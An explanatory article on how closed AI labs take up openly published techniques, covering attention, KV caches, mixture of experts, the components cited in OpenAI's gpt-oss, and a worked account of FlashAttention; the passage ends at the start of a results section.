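# How Closed AI Labs Take Up Openly Published Techniques

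## How frontier models are built, and which labs publish their methods

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how much of their work they publish. A closed lab sells access to its best models but publishes neither their weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) nor how it trained them. An open lab, which may be a company or a university group, publishes its methods, usually with model weights or code. Closed labs can read everything that open labs publish without disclosing their own methods. Both kinds of lab nevertheless build their frontier models, the most capable at a given time, in broadly the same way.

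### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge amount of text to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

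Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which answers people prefer. Since 2024 labs have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers are easy to check. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, the chief executive of the closed lab Anthropic, described this as a new second stage on which every company was still spending little. He wrote that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was then enough for huge gains, and that companies were already working to spend hundreds of millions.

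### Attention and the KV cache

The design underneath current language models is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced at Google for machine translation. Its central step, attention, lets the model combine information from different places in a text. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information the position can supply to others, and the value carries the information itself. To update a token, the model multiplies its query with another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weightings that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weightings.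 For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with dₖ for the length of a key, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, softmax gives them weightings of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when scores are very large, softmax leaves the optimizer with almost no signal. A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values. The smaller of the two models in the 2017 paper had eight heads with keys of 64 numbers each. Because the model compares every token with every other, doubling the length of a text quadruples the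 number of scores.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can attend only to what came before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows. The software stores them in the KV cache (for "key-value"), which the model rereads for each new token, instead of recomputing them. This saves a lot of arithmetic but uses a lot of memory. The half of the 2017 model that writes the translation had six layers, so a cache of its own output would need 2 × 6 × 8 × 64 = 6,144 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a text of a million tokens would fill about 12 gigabytes, and that model was tiny by present standards. Each user's conversation needs its own cache, so cache size is one of the main limits on how cheaply a company can serve long texts.

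### Mixture of experts, and the cost of moving data

After each attention step, every token passes through a feed-forward network, a further block of calculations that holds a large share of the model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designer replaces this block with many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and adds a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then hold far more weights without a matching rise in computation per token. Muse Spark Open, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, for any one token. The other 95% still take up memory, since the next token may need different experts. Mixture-of-experts models are older than the transformer, and one was among the translation systems that Vaswani and colleagues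 compared with their own.

Memory matters for speed as well as capacity, because chips calculate much faster than they fetch numbers. A GPU, the type of chip on which most labs train and run their models, keeps the weights and the KV cache in a large main memory, but has to move them close to its arithmetic units, a small amount at a time, before it can use them. According to Meta, the graphics processor in Apple's M5 Ultra, a desktop chip, reads memory at 1.2 terabytes per second. At one byte per weight, reading Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active weights at that speed takes 35 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 84 billion in total, which a chip capable of 50 trillion operations a second would finish in under 2 milliseconds. Such a chip would be idle most of the time, waiting for data. Data centres reduce this waste by processing many users'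 tokens together, so that each reading of a weight serves several tokens, but the chip still has to read each user's KV cache separately. A method that reads main memory less often can therefore make a model considerably faster even if it doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

### Techniques and compute multipliers

A technique here means a reusable method for building, training or running a model, such as attention, a specific rule for updating weights, or a specific order for moving data through a GPU. A model's weights, outputs and training data also pass between companies, but they are not techniques. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta drew some of the training data for an earlier model, Muse Spark, from Alibaba's Qwen and from openly available models by OpenAI and Google. A developer can benefit from another model's outputs in this way without learning anything about how the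 other company built it.

The usual measure of a technique's value is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given result. Amodei illustrates it with a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40% of some set of important coding tasks. A technique with a multiplier of 2 would reach the same 40% for $5 million. Amodei argues that, in practice, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model rather than save the money.

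Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such techniques. Often they have a multiplier of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. If their effects multiplied cleanly, eight techniques worth 1.2 each would cut the computation by a factor of 4.3. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By early 2025 Amodei's guess was about 4 a year, which also included more efficient use of hardware. These are the impressions of an insider at one closed lab, and the essay does not list the techniques behind them, so outsiders can't check the sizes.

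A multiplier can also change with the size of the training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a wider comparison of rich and poor labs by the research group Epoch AI, points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more as training runs get larger. If a university group measures a factor of 1.3 on a small model, the same technique could be worth more than that, or nothing, to a company with a thousand times the hardware.

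### Open and closed labs at the end of 2026

Developers disclose their models to varying degrees. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also include the training data and code. Models such as Claude and GPT are available only through their developers' services.

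| What the developer releases | Examples | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a running model | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder | The model's answers |
| Weights | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Meta's Muse Spark Open | The model's size and structure |
| Weights, training data and code | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The whole process |

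Most of the strongest open models belong in the middle row, and weights alone reveal little about training. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay calls the release of weights "open distribution" because users still cannot see how the developer made the model or what data went into it. Mozilla, the software organisation behind Firefox, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with its full data recipe. A company such as DeepSeek is an open lab in the fuller sense because it also publishes papers explaining its methods. Even then, readers have to take part of the account on trust. Amodei says outsiders can verify the size of one DeepSeek model but not how many tokens it was trained on.

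The best closed models are modestly ahead of the best open ones. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla found closed models in the top four places of one widely used index and open models in the next four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger.

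Companies also switch between open and closed releases. Meta built its reputation in the field on the open Llama models, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay arguing that open AI was the way forward. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a proprietary model, withholding the architecture and code, though Quartz noted that the company hoped to open later versions. It did so in October with Muse Spark Open, days after unveiling its stronger, closed Muse Wonder models, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released when version 1.3 was already out. Because Meta keeps its best models closed, it ends the year as a closed lab, although it releases some older work openly.

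The Chinese company Baidu, by contrast, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, but by August Stanford HAI counted its Qwen3.8-Max among the most powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google also offer downloadable models, gpt-oss and Gemma, which are weaker than the ones they sell. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe a company's current policy towards its best models, which can change within a year.

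### How the leading US labs stopped publishing

In 2017 Google invented the transformer, the most important technique in the field, and published it. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the attention formula, the number and width of the layers, the training data (about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences for one of the two tasks), the optimizer's settings and the schedule for changing its step size. It reports that the larger model took 3.5 days to train on eight Nvidia P100 chips. A competent reader could rebuild the system from the paper. Both closed and open labs have since built on it, and Landay claims more broadly that nearly every major advance in model architecture, including mixture-of-experts routing, came out of published research.

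By March 2023 the practice at the frontier had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer, that OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback followed. It withholds the model's size and the rest of the architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, without saying how much weight each carried. The report includes a chart showing that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which keeps readers from working out how much computation it took.

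Anthropic has been similarly guarded. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" and declined to be more exact.

Google, where the transformer was developed, kept publishing its methods freely for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that report and the lab's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. The embargo only delays papers, but six months is about twice the gap that Raschka measured between the best open and closed models, so the delay can give a lab most of the lead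 it needs over competitors. The review has no time limit, and the Financial Times found that it had made studies harder to publish when they revealed commercially valuable techniques.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, acknowledged the change in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti took Hassabis to believe that the loss of sharing slows the field, but people at the top labs had tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy made no difference, because researchers change employers so fast that the work might as well be public. For example, Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who proposed the scaled attention formula in the 2017 paper, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026.

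Both views concern the speed of the field as a whole, not how the benefits divide between open and closed labs. Suppose an open lab publishes a technique with a compute multiplier of 2, and a closed lab adopts it and adds a secret one worth 1.5. The closed lab now gets three times as much from each chip as before and the open lab twice as much, although the open lab made the larger discovery. If the secret stays secret and the pattern repeats, the closed lab's lead grows. If the secret gets out within a few months, through a departing employee or because an open lab works it out independently, the closed lab gains little more than a head start. Epoch AI observes that open and closed labs copy each other, and that the big labs have reason to keep following the academic literature. Who gains when one side publishes and the other does not therefore depends on how much closed labs take from what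 they read and how long they can keep their own discoveries secret.

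## What counts as adoption, and how an outsider can tell

A closed lab adopts a technique when it uses the technique because it learned of it from outside. To show that this has happened, an outsider has to establish four things:

1. Prior publication: the technique was public before the lab started using it.
2. Use: the lab runs the technique in a model or in its training software. Reading the paper or trying the idea once is not enough.
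3. Sameness: what the lab uses is materially the same technique, and not a different solution to the same problem.
4. Outside source: the lab learned of the technique from a paper, from released code or from a person who already knew it.

A lab's use of a technique is usually the hardest thing to establish, because closed labs keep their methods secret. Even when a lab discloses that it uses a technique, it may be unclear where the lab got it, since two groups can end up with the same technique without either learning it from the other.

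### Independent discovery and common ancestry

Several cases of independent discovery involve the methods models use to track word order. Attention alone ignores order, so a transformer needs some signal of each token's position. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which Su described in a Chinese blog post, *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2021). The software takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by an angle θ per token, a query at position 7 has turned by 7θ and a key at position 4 by 4θ. Position affects their score only through the difference, 3θ, so the model responds to how far apart the two tokens are. Each pair turns at its own speed, with the fastest completing a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in tens of thousands.

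A model trained only on short texts does badly on longer ones, whose positions produce angles it hasn't seen. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed squeezing the positions of a long text into the range the model already knew. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev proposed the same thing at about the same time. Peng's group had meanwhile posted a refinement that squeezes the fast-turning pairs less than the slow ones. The simplest way to do this is to raise one constant, normally 10,000, in the formula for the angles. Meta then released a programming model, Code Llama, with the constant set to 1 million, and called the method "adjusted base frequency". *YaRN* counts this as a use of the Peng group's method. The formula is the same, but that doesn't show whether Meta's engineers had read the post or found the method themselves.

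Researchers at the same company can also develop a technique independently. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) at Google Research introduced grouped-query attention, a way of shrinking the KV cache, in *GQA*. They note that Markus Rabe had developed it independently, and they cite code for his version in a public Google library.

Two labs may also share a technique because both took it from the same older paper. OpenAI and DeepSeek both build mixture-of-experts models, and the design comes from work Google researchers published in 2017. An outsider who knows only that both companies route tokens through experts can't conclude that either learned it from the other. A match is evidence only if it involves something newer than the shared source, such as a routing rule that only one of them had published.

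### Products built on open weights

In 2026 several US companies built commercial models on Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) contrasts this with the more familiar complaint that Chinese labs copy American models. In March Cursor, the maker of a popular AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) instead credits users who spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. In a statement reproduced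 by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership".

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of the later Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet outperformed both Kimi K3 and the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into Thomson-1, which does document review that the company previously gave to Claude.

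None of this is adoption of a technique, and neither is training on a rival's outputs. Cursor runs whatever attention design Moonshot built into Kimi K2.5, but it got the design as part of a finished model. It didn't need to understand the design, compare it with alternatives or be able to train a model with it from scratch. Cursor would be adopting the design if it later trained a new model of its own and chose the same design.

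### Ranking the evidence

The evidence about what closed labs use comes in five main kinds, here from strongest to weakest:

1. The lab's own document. A technical report or model card can name a technique and cite its origin, which may settle all four conditions at once. The lab still chooses what to put in.
2. Released weights or code. Anyone can inspect the structure of a released model, so its use of a given attention design is beyond dispute. The weights don't show where the lab got the idea, and they contain little trace of the software or the procedure that produced them.
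3. Statements by staff. Named employees know the work at first hand, but they also represent their employer and tend to speak in general terms.
4. Press reports from insiders. The reader depends on an anonymous person's knowledge and motives, and on how well the reporter understood the technical details.
5. Inference from speed or price. A cheaper or faster model could result from any of a dozen techniques, from better chips, or from a decision to accept a lower profit.

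This order applies to evidence of what a lab uses. An employee's statement can be better evidence than the weights when the question is how the lab learned of a technique.

Outsiders have a better chance of detecting a borrowed model than a borrowed technique. Composer 2 was available only through Cursor's product, yet its answers contained enough clues to identify Kimi. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, presented a way to compute ordinary attention while accessing main memory less often. This technique produces the same answers as the slower method, so a closed lab could use it for years without any customer being able to tell.

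### The published components of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a document that cites the origin of most of their parts. Outsiders therefore have the two strongest kinds of evidence about the same model, which is rare for a closed lab. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers. Each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks four for each token, so a token uses only 5.1 billion weights. Training took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. The table lists ten components that OpenAI took from published work or compares with it.

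| Component | What it does | Origin | First published | Kind of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Cuts memory traffic during attention | Stanford University and the University at Buffalo | 2022 | Academic |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers entering each block in a steady range | University of Edinburgh | 2019 | Academic |
| Triton | Language for writing fast GPU programs | Harvard University | 2019 | Academic |
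| Attention sinks | Give unneeded attention somewhere to go | MIT, with Meta | September 2023 | Mainly academic |
| "Off-by-one" attention | Lets a head attend to nothing | Blog post by Evan Miller | 2023 | Independent |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | Blog post by Jianlin Su of Zhuiyi Technology, China | March 2021 | Independent, later a company paper |
| YaRN | Extends rotary embeddings to longer texts | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | September 2023 | Open lab |
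| Grouped-query attention | Shrinks the KV cache | Google | May 2023 | Big company |
| SwiGLU | Lets one set of numbers scale another inside each expert | Google | February 2020 | Big company |
| PyTorch | General software for building and training models | Facebook, now Meta | 2019 (paper) | Big company |

Only one of the ten, YaRN, came mainly from open labs. Universities produced four, and independent writers produced two. The other three came from Google and Facebook, which published more freely in those years than they do now. The most recent item dates from September 2023, almost two years before the release.

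Dating adoption from the reference list alone would give some wrong dates. OpenAI cites rotary embeddings in a journal version from 2024, three years after Su's blog post. Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024) says that all six people who wrote the formal paper worked at Zhuiyi Technology. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) says that the method had already attracted wide interest among some Chinese researchers, and aims to bring it to the wider academic community. By 2023 the method was in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, PaLM and LLaMA, according to a later EleutherAI post. OpenAI could have picked it up from any of these, and the definition of adoption doesn't depend on which.

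Sameness is clearest for grouped-query attention. Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all the heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache dramatically but costs some quality. Ainslie and colleagues tried a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. They took Google's T5-XXL model, averaged the keys and values within each group, and trained the result for a further 5% of the original number of steps:

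| Version of T5-XXL | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 | 46.6 |

OpenAI's model has 64 query heads that share eight sets of keys and values, the same number of sets that Google's researchers settled on. Each key or value is 64 numbers long, so each layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token, compared with 8,192 if every query head had its own set. Half of the 36 layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so the other 18 account for nearly all of the cache. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 4.8 gigabytes instead of 39.

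OpenAI reached that length with YaRN, which treats the rotating pairs in the queries and keys according to their speed. It leaves pairs that complete many turns within the original text length unchanged, because the model uses them to tell nearby tokens apart. It slows pairs that never complete a turn by the ratio of the new length to the old, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also multiplies all the attention scores by a factor that grows slowly with the ratio. For a text 32 times the original length, the factor recommended for Meta's Llama models is about 1.8. Peng's group reported that YaRN needed a tenth as many training tokens as earlier methods.

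Attention sinks are a harder case. Softmax makes the weightings in each head add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), Miller proposed adding 1 to the sum by which softmax divides:

weighting of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

If three tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax still gives each of them a third of the attention. With the extra 1, they get about 2% between them, and the head contributes almost nothing. Later that year, a group at MIT and Meta found that existing models worked around this by putting their spare attention on the first few tokens of a text. The models produced gibberish when software deleted those tokens from the cache to save memory, but ran stably over 4 million tokens when it always kept the first four. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes this work and adds that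 a model needs only one such token if it is trained with a dedicated one from the start.

OpenAI replaced Miller's constant 1 with a number that each head learns in training. It calls its method "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites both. The MIT account overstates this by saying that OpenAI explicitly attributes the choice to the group's research. OpenAI's method is closer to Miller's formula than to MIT's. As the MIT group notes, its own dedicated token can attract more attention from some queries than from others, whereas OpenAI's number is the same for all queries. The citations show that OpenAI knew of both by August 2025. It probably learned from them, but its engineers may have found the fix first and the references afterwards.

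Evidence that two labs worked on the same problem is an even weaker sign of adoption. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's method with the gated attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The two methods deal with excess attention to the first token in different ways, and neither company adopted the other's technique.

Triton is a less clear case of a technique from outside. Philippe Tillet, the lead author of the 2019 paper, is among the contributors to gpt-oss, and much of Triton's later development took place at OpenAI. Triton was public before OpenAI used it, so it counts as adoption, but its inventor also joined the company.

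### What gpt-oss reveals about OpenAI's secret models

The gpt-oss release proves that OpenAI knows these techniques and can run them in a large training project, but not that it uses any of them in the models it sells. The document links gpt-oss to those models in a few places, all involving OpenAI's own work. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. The filters that removed dangerous biological material from the training data came from GPT-4o, and the reinforcement learning was similar to that of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. OpenAI does not state anywhere that GPT-4o or o3 uses rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention or anything else in the table of components.

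OpenAI also had a good reason to build gpt-oss from public parts. Anyone who downloads a model can read its architecture off the weights, so the release would have revealed any secret attention design. The level of detail in the document fits this explanation. OpenAI describes the architecture closely, down to the number of heads, and cites outside work for most of it. It says much less about the reinforcement learning, which nobody can reconstruct from the weights, and omits the algorithm, the scoring rule and the amount of computation. It describes the training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI therefore selected the disclosed techniques for a model it was giving away, and they may not be typical of its best models.

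Some of them are still likely to be used in the closed models too. Engineers use PyTorch and Triton across many projects, and a company would gain little by maintaining a separate set of tools for a model it gives away. The same goes for FlashAttention, which saves memory and time without changing a model's answers. The case is weaker for YaRN or the learned number in softmax, because OpenAI may have better private alternatives.

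The scores suggest that any such alternatives were not decisive in 2025. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, between OpenAI's closed models o3-mini (80.7%) and o4-mini (85.2%). On a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers, it came within two percentage points of o4-mini. So a model with a largely public architecture came close to a closed model that OpenAI had released only four months earlier. The unpublished training data and reinforcement learning may well have mattered more.

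### A cost reduction by unknown means

Press reports rarely support conclusions as firm as these. At the end of June 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions, reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues of a way to cut the cost of running existing models by more than half. When OpenAI applied the new methods to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, the number of Nvidia GPUs serving them fell at one point to a couple of hundred. The number had probably never been very large, because these visitors have only limited use of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users by more than half* notes that the earlier number is unknown and that the savings might not carry over to the full product.

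The Information did not know what OpenAI had done. It suggested storing numbers with fewer bits (quantization), reusing cached keys and values, processing more queries together, or sending easy queries to smaller models. All of these are public ideas, and OpenAI had already used quantization to store most of the weights of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits each. Its engineers could have improved a public technique, combined several, or found something new.

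The Decoder mentions that DeepSeek had just released an open method that runs models 60 to 85% faster, but its figures don't fit OpenAI's well. If a chip handles 1.6 to 1.85 times as many requests, the cost of each falls by 38 to 46%, which is less than half. The order of events is also unclear, because OpenAI's engineers had spoken to their colleagues earlier in the month. DeepSeek's method could still have been one of several that OpenAI used, but without a named technique, an outsider can't check whether the two labs used the same one or whether it was published first. The report is evidence that OpenAI became more efficient, but it shouldn't be counted as an example of either adoption or successful secret research.

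### DeepSeek and the ideas behind o1

In January 2025 the evidence came from a named executive, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen. DeepSeek had just published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a paper describing its training. OpenAI had released the first model of this kind, o1, four months earlier and had kept the method secret. Chen congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that the paper showed DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had reached while developing o1. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his statement in full.

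OpenAI was using these ideas before DeepSeek published them and had not published them itself, so neither lab adopted them from the other's publications. By Chen's account this is independent discovery, and Chen was one of the few people who could compare both methods. The statement served OpenAI by establishing that it had been first, but it also credited DeepSeek with real research. *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025) reported that OpenAI was suggesting that same week that DeepSeek had copied from its models. Both accounts could be true, since a lab can work out a training method for itself and still train on a rival's outputs.

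"Independently" has a limited meaning here. The release of o1 had shown every lab that long reasoning improved results, and a lab that knows a goal is reachable can search for the method with more confidence. The basic idea was also widespread. One researcher in the same commentary had been training models with automatically checked answers since 2019, and thought the method had started to work mainly because the underlying models had improved. If that is right, several labs were likely to succeed at about the same time, with or without each other's papers.

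Chen didn't say which ideas the two companies had in common, so an outsider can't conclude that o1 uses a specific part of DeepSeek's paper, such as its procedure for scoring answers. Other commentators expected OpenAI to take up DeepSeek's efficiency methods and combine them with its greater computing power. That would be adoption, but in January 2025 it was only a prediction.

After DeepSeek published its R1 paper, independent discovery became much harder to establish. A researcher in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. A closed lab that introduced a similar method that summer could have learned it from DeepSeek's paper, from a former OpenAI employee or from its own experiments, and the finished model would look much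 the same in each case.

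## FlashAttention: an academic method that closed labs use

Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published FlashAttention in 2022 with three Stanford colleagues and Atri Rudra of the University at Buffalo. The method computes ordinary attention faster, and the team released the code for free. OpenAI and Google have both since written that they use FlashAttention, so the evidence in this case is stronger than in most.

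### Why ordinary attention is slow

In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each d numbers long. The attention scores for a text of N tokens form an N × N table. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so each head has 65,536 numbers in its queries but about a million scores.

Standard software computes attention in three separate steps:

1. It multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the N × N scores to main memory.
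2. It reads the scores back, applies softmax, and writes the N × N weightings to main memory.
3. It reads the weightings back, multiplies them by the values, and writes the output.

Each large table is therefore written to main memory once and read back once, although the result the model needs has only N × d numbers. The tables also take up space. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention*, a technical review of the method, puts the size of one table at 16 megabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens and 1 gigabyte for 16,384.

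GPUs also have a much faster but much smaller memory next to their arithmetic units. On the Nvidia A100, which Dao's group used for its tests, main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The chip's 108 processors each have 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, about 20 megabytes in total, which transfers an estimated 19 terabytes per second. This memory can hold only a small piece of the full table of scores.

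### Softmax one block at a time

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, a method called tiling. It loads one block of each into on-chip memory, carries out all three steps there, and never writes the scores or weightings to main memory.

Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a sum over all the tokens, so the weighting of the first token depends on scores that the software hasn't computed yet. The software also subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because even e⁸⁹ is too big for a standard 32-bit number. The subtraction doesn't affect the weightings, but it requires knowing the largest score in advance.

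The solution, called online softmax, is to keep three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ), and the weighted total of values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the software updates them:

m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

The factor e^(m − m′) converts the old totals to what they would have been if computed with the new maximum from the start. After the last block, the output is o divided by ℓ.

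In a small example, one query attends to four tokens split into two blocks. The tokens in the first block have scores of 1 and 2 and values of 10 and 20, and those in the second have scores of 4 and 3 and values of 30 and 40.

| | After the first block | After the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum m | 2 | 4 |
| Sum ℓ | e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368 | 1.368 × e⁻² + e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.553 |
| Total o | 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68 | 23.68 × e⁻² + 1 × 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 47.92 |

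The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86. Ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.24, which also produce 30.86. The block-by-block calculation never held more than two scores in memory at once. In a real model, each value is a list of d numbers and each block contains many tokens, but the procedure is the same.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Training also requires a backward pass, which works back from the model's errors to find how to adjust each weight. Standard software keeps the N × N weightings for this. FlashAttention discards them and stores only the output and the final m and ℓ for each query. In the backward pass, it reloads the queries and keys block by block and recomputes the weightings on the chip.

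This adds arithmetic, but fetching the stored table would take longer. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on one A100, for a forward and backward pass of attention in GPT-2 medium:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

At 1.5 terabytes per second, the standard method takes 27 milliseconds to move 40.3 gigabytes of data, which is about two thirds of its total running time. FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic but runs almost six times as fast.

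The group also worked out how the traffic grows. Standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers, while FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. The keys and values contain about Nd numbers, so they fill about Nd/M blocks. For each block, the software goes through all the queries once, which moves another Nd numbers. Multiplying Nd/M passes by Nd numbers per pass gives N²d²/M.

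With 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory and two bytes per number, M is 50,000. For GPT-2's N of 1,024 and d of 64, the formulas give about 1.1 million for standard attention and 86,000 for FlashAttention, a 13-fold difference. If d is 128, the FlashAttention figure rises to about 340,000 and the difference shrinks to 3.4-fold. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they only roughly predict the real reduction, which was ninefold in the test above.

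For long texts, standard attention moves roughly M/d² times as much data to and from the GPU's main memory as FlashAttention does, where M is the size of on-chip memory and d is the head dimension. This ratio doesn't depend on the text's length, N, so FlashAttention's memory traffic still grows with N², as does its arithmetic. Only its extra storage grows in proportion to N. Dao's group also proved that no method of computing exact attention can reduce memory traffic below the order of N²d²/M across the whole range of on-chip memory sizes, so later versions had to gain speed in other ways.

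### Results in 2022

The group trained GPT-2 models on eight A100s with FlashAttention and with two existing libraries, one from Hugging Face and Nvidia's more heavily optimised Megatron-LM:

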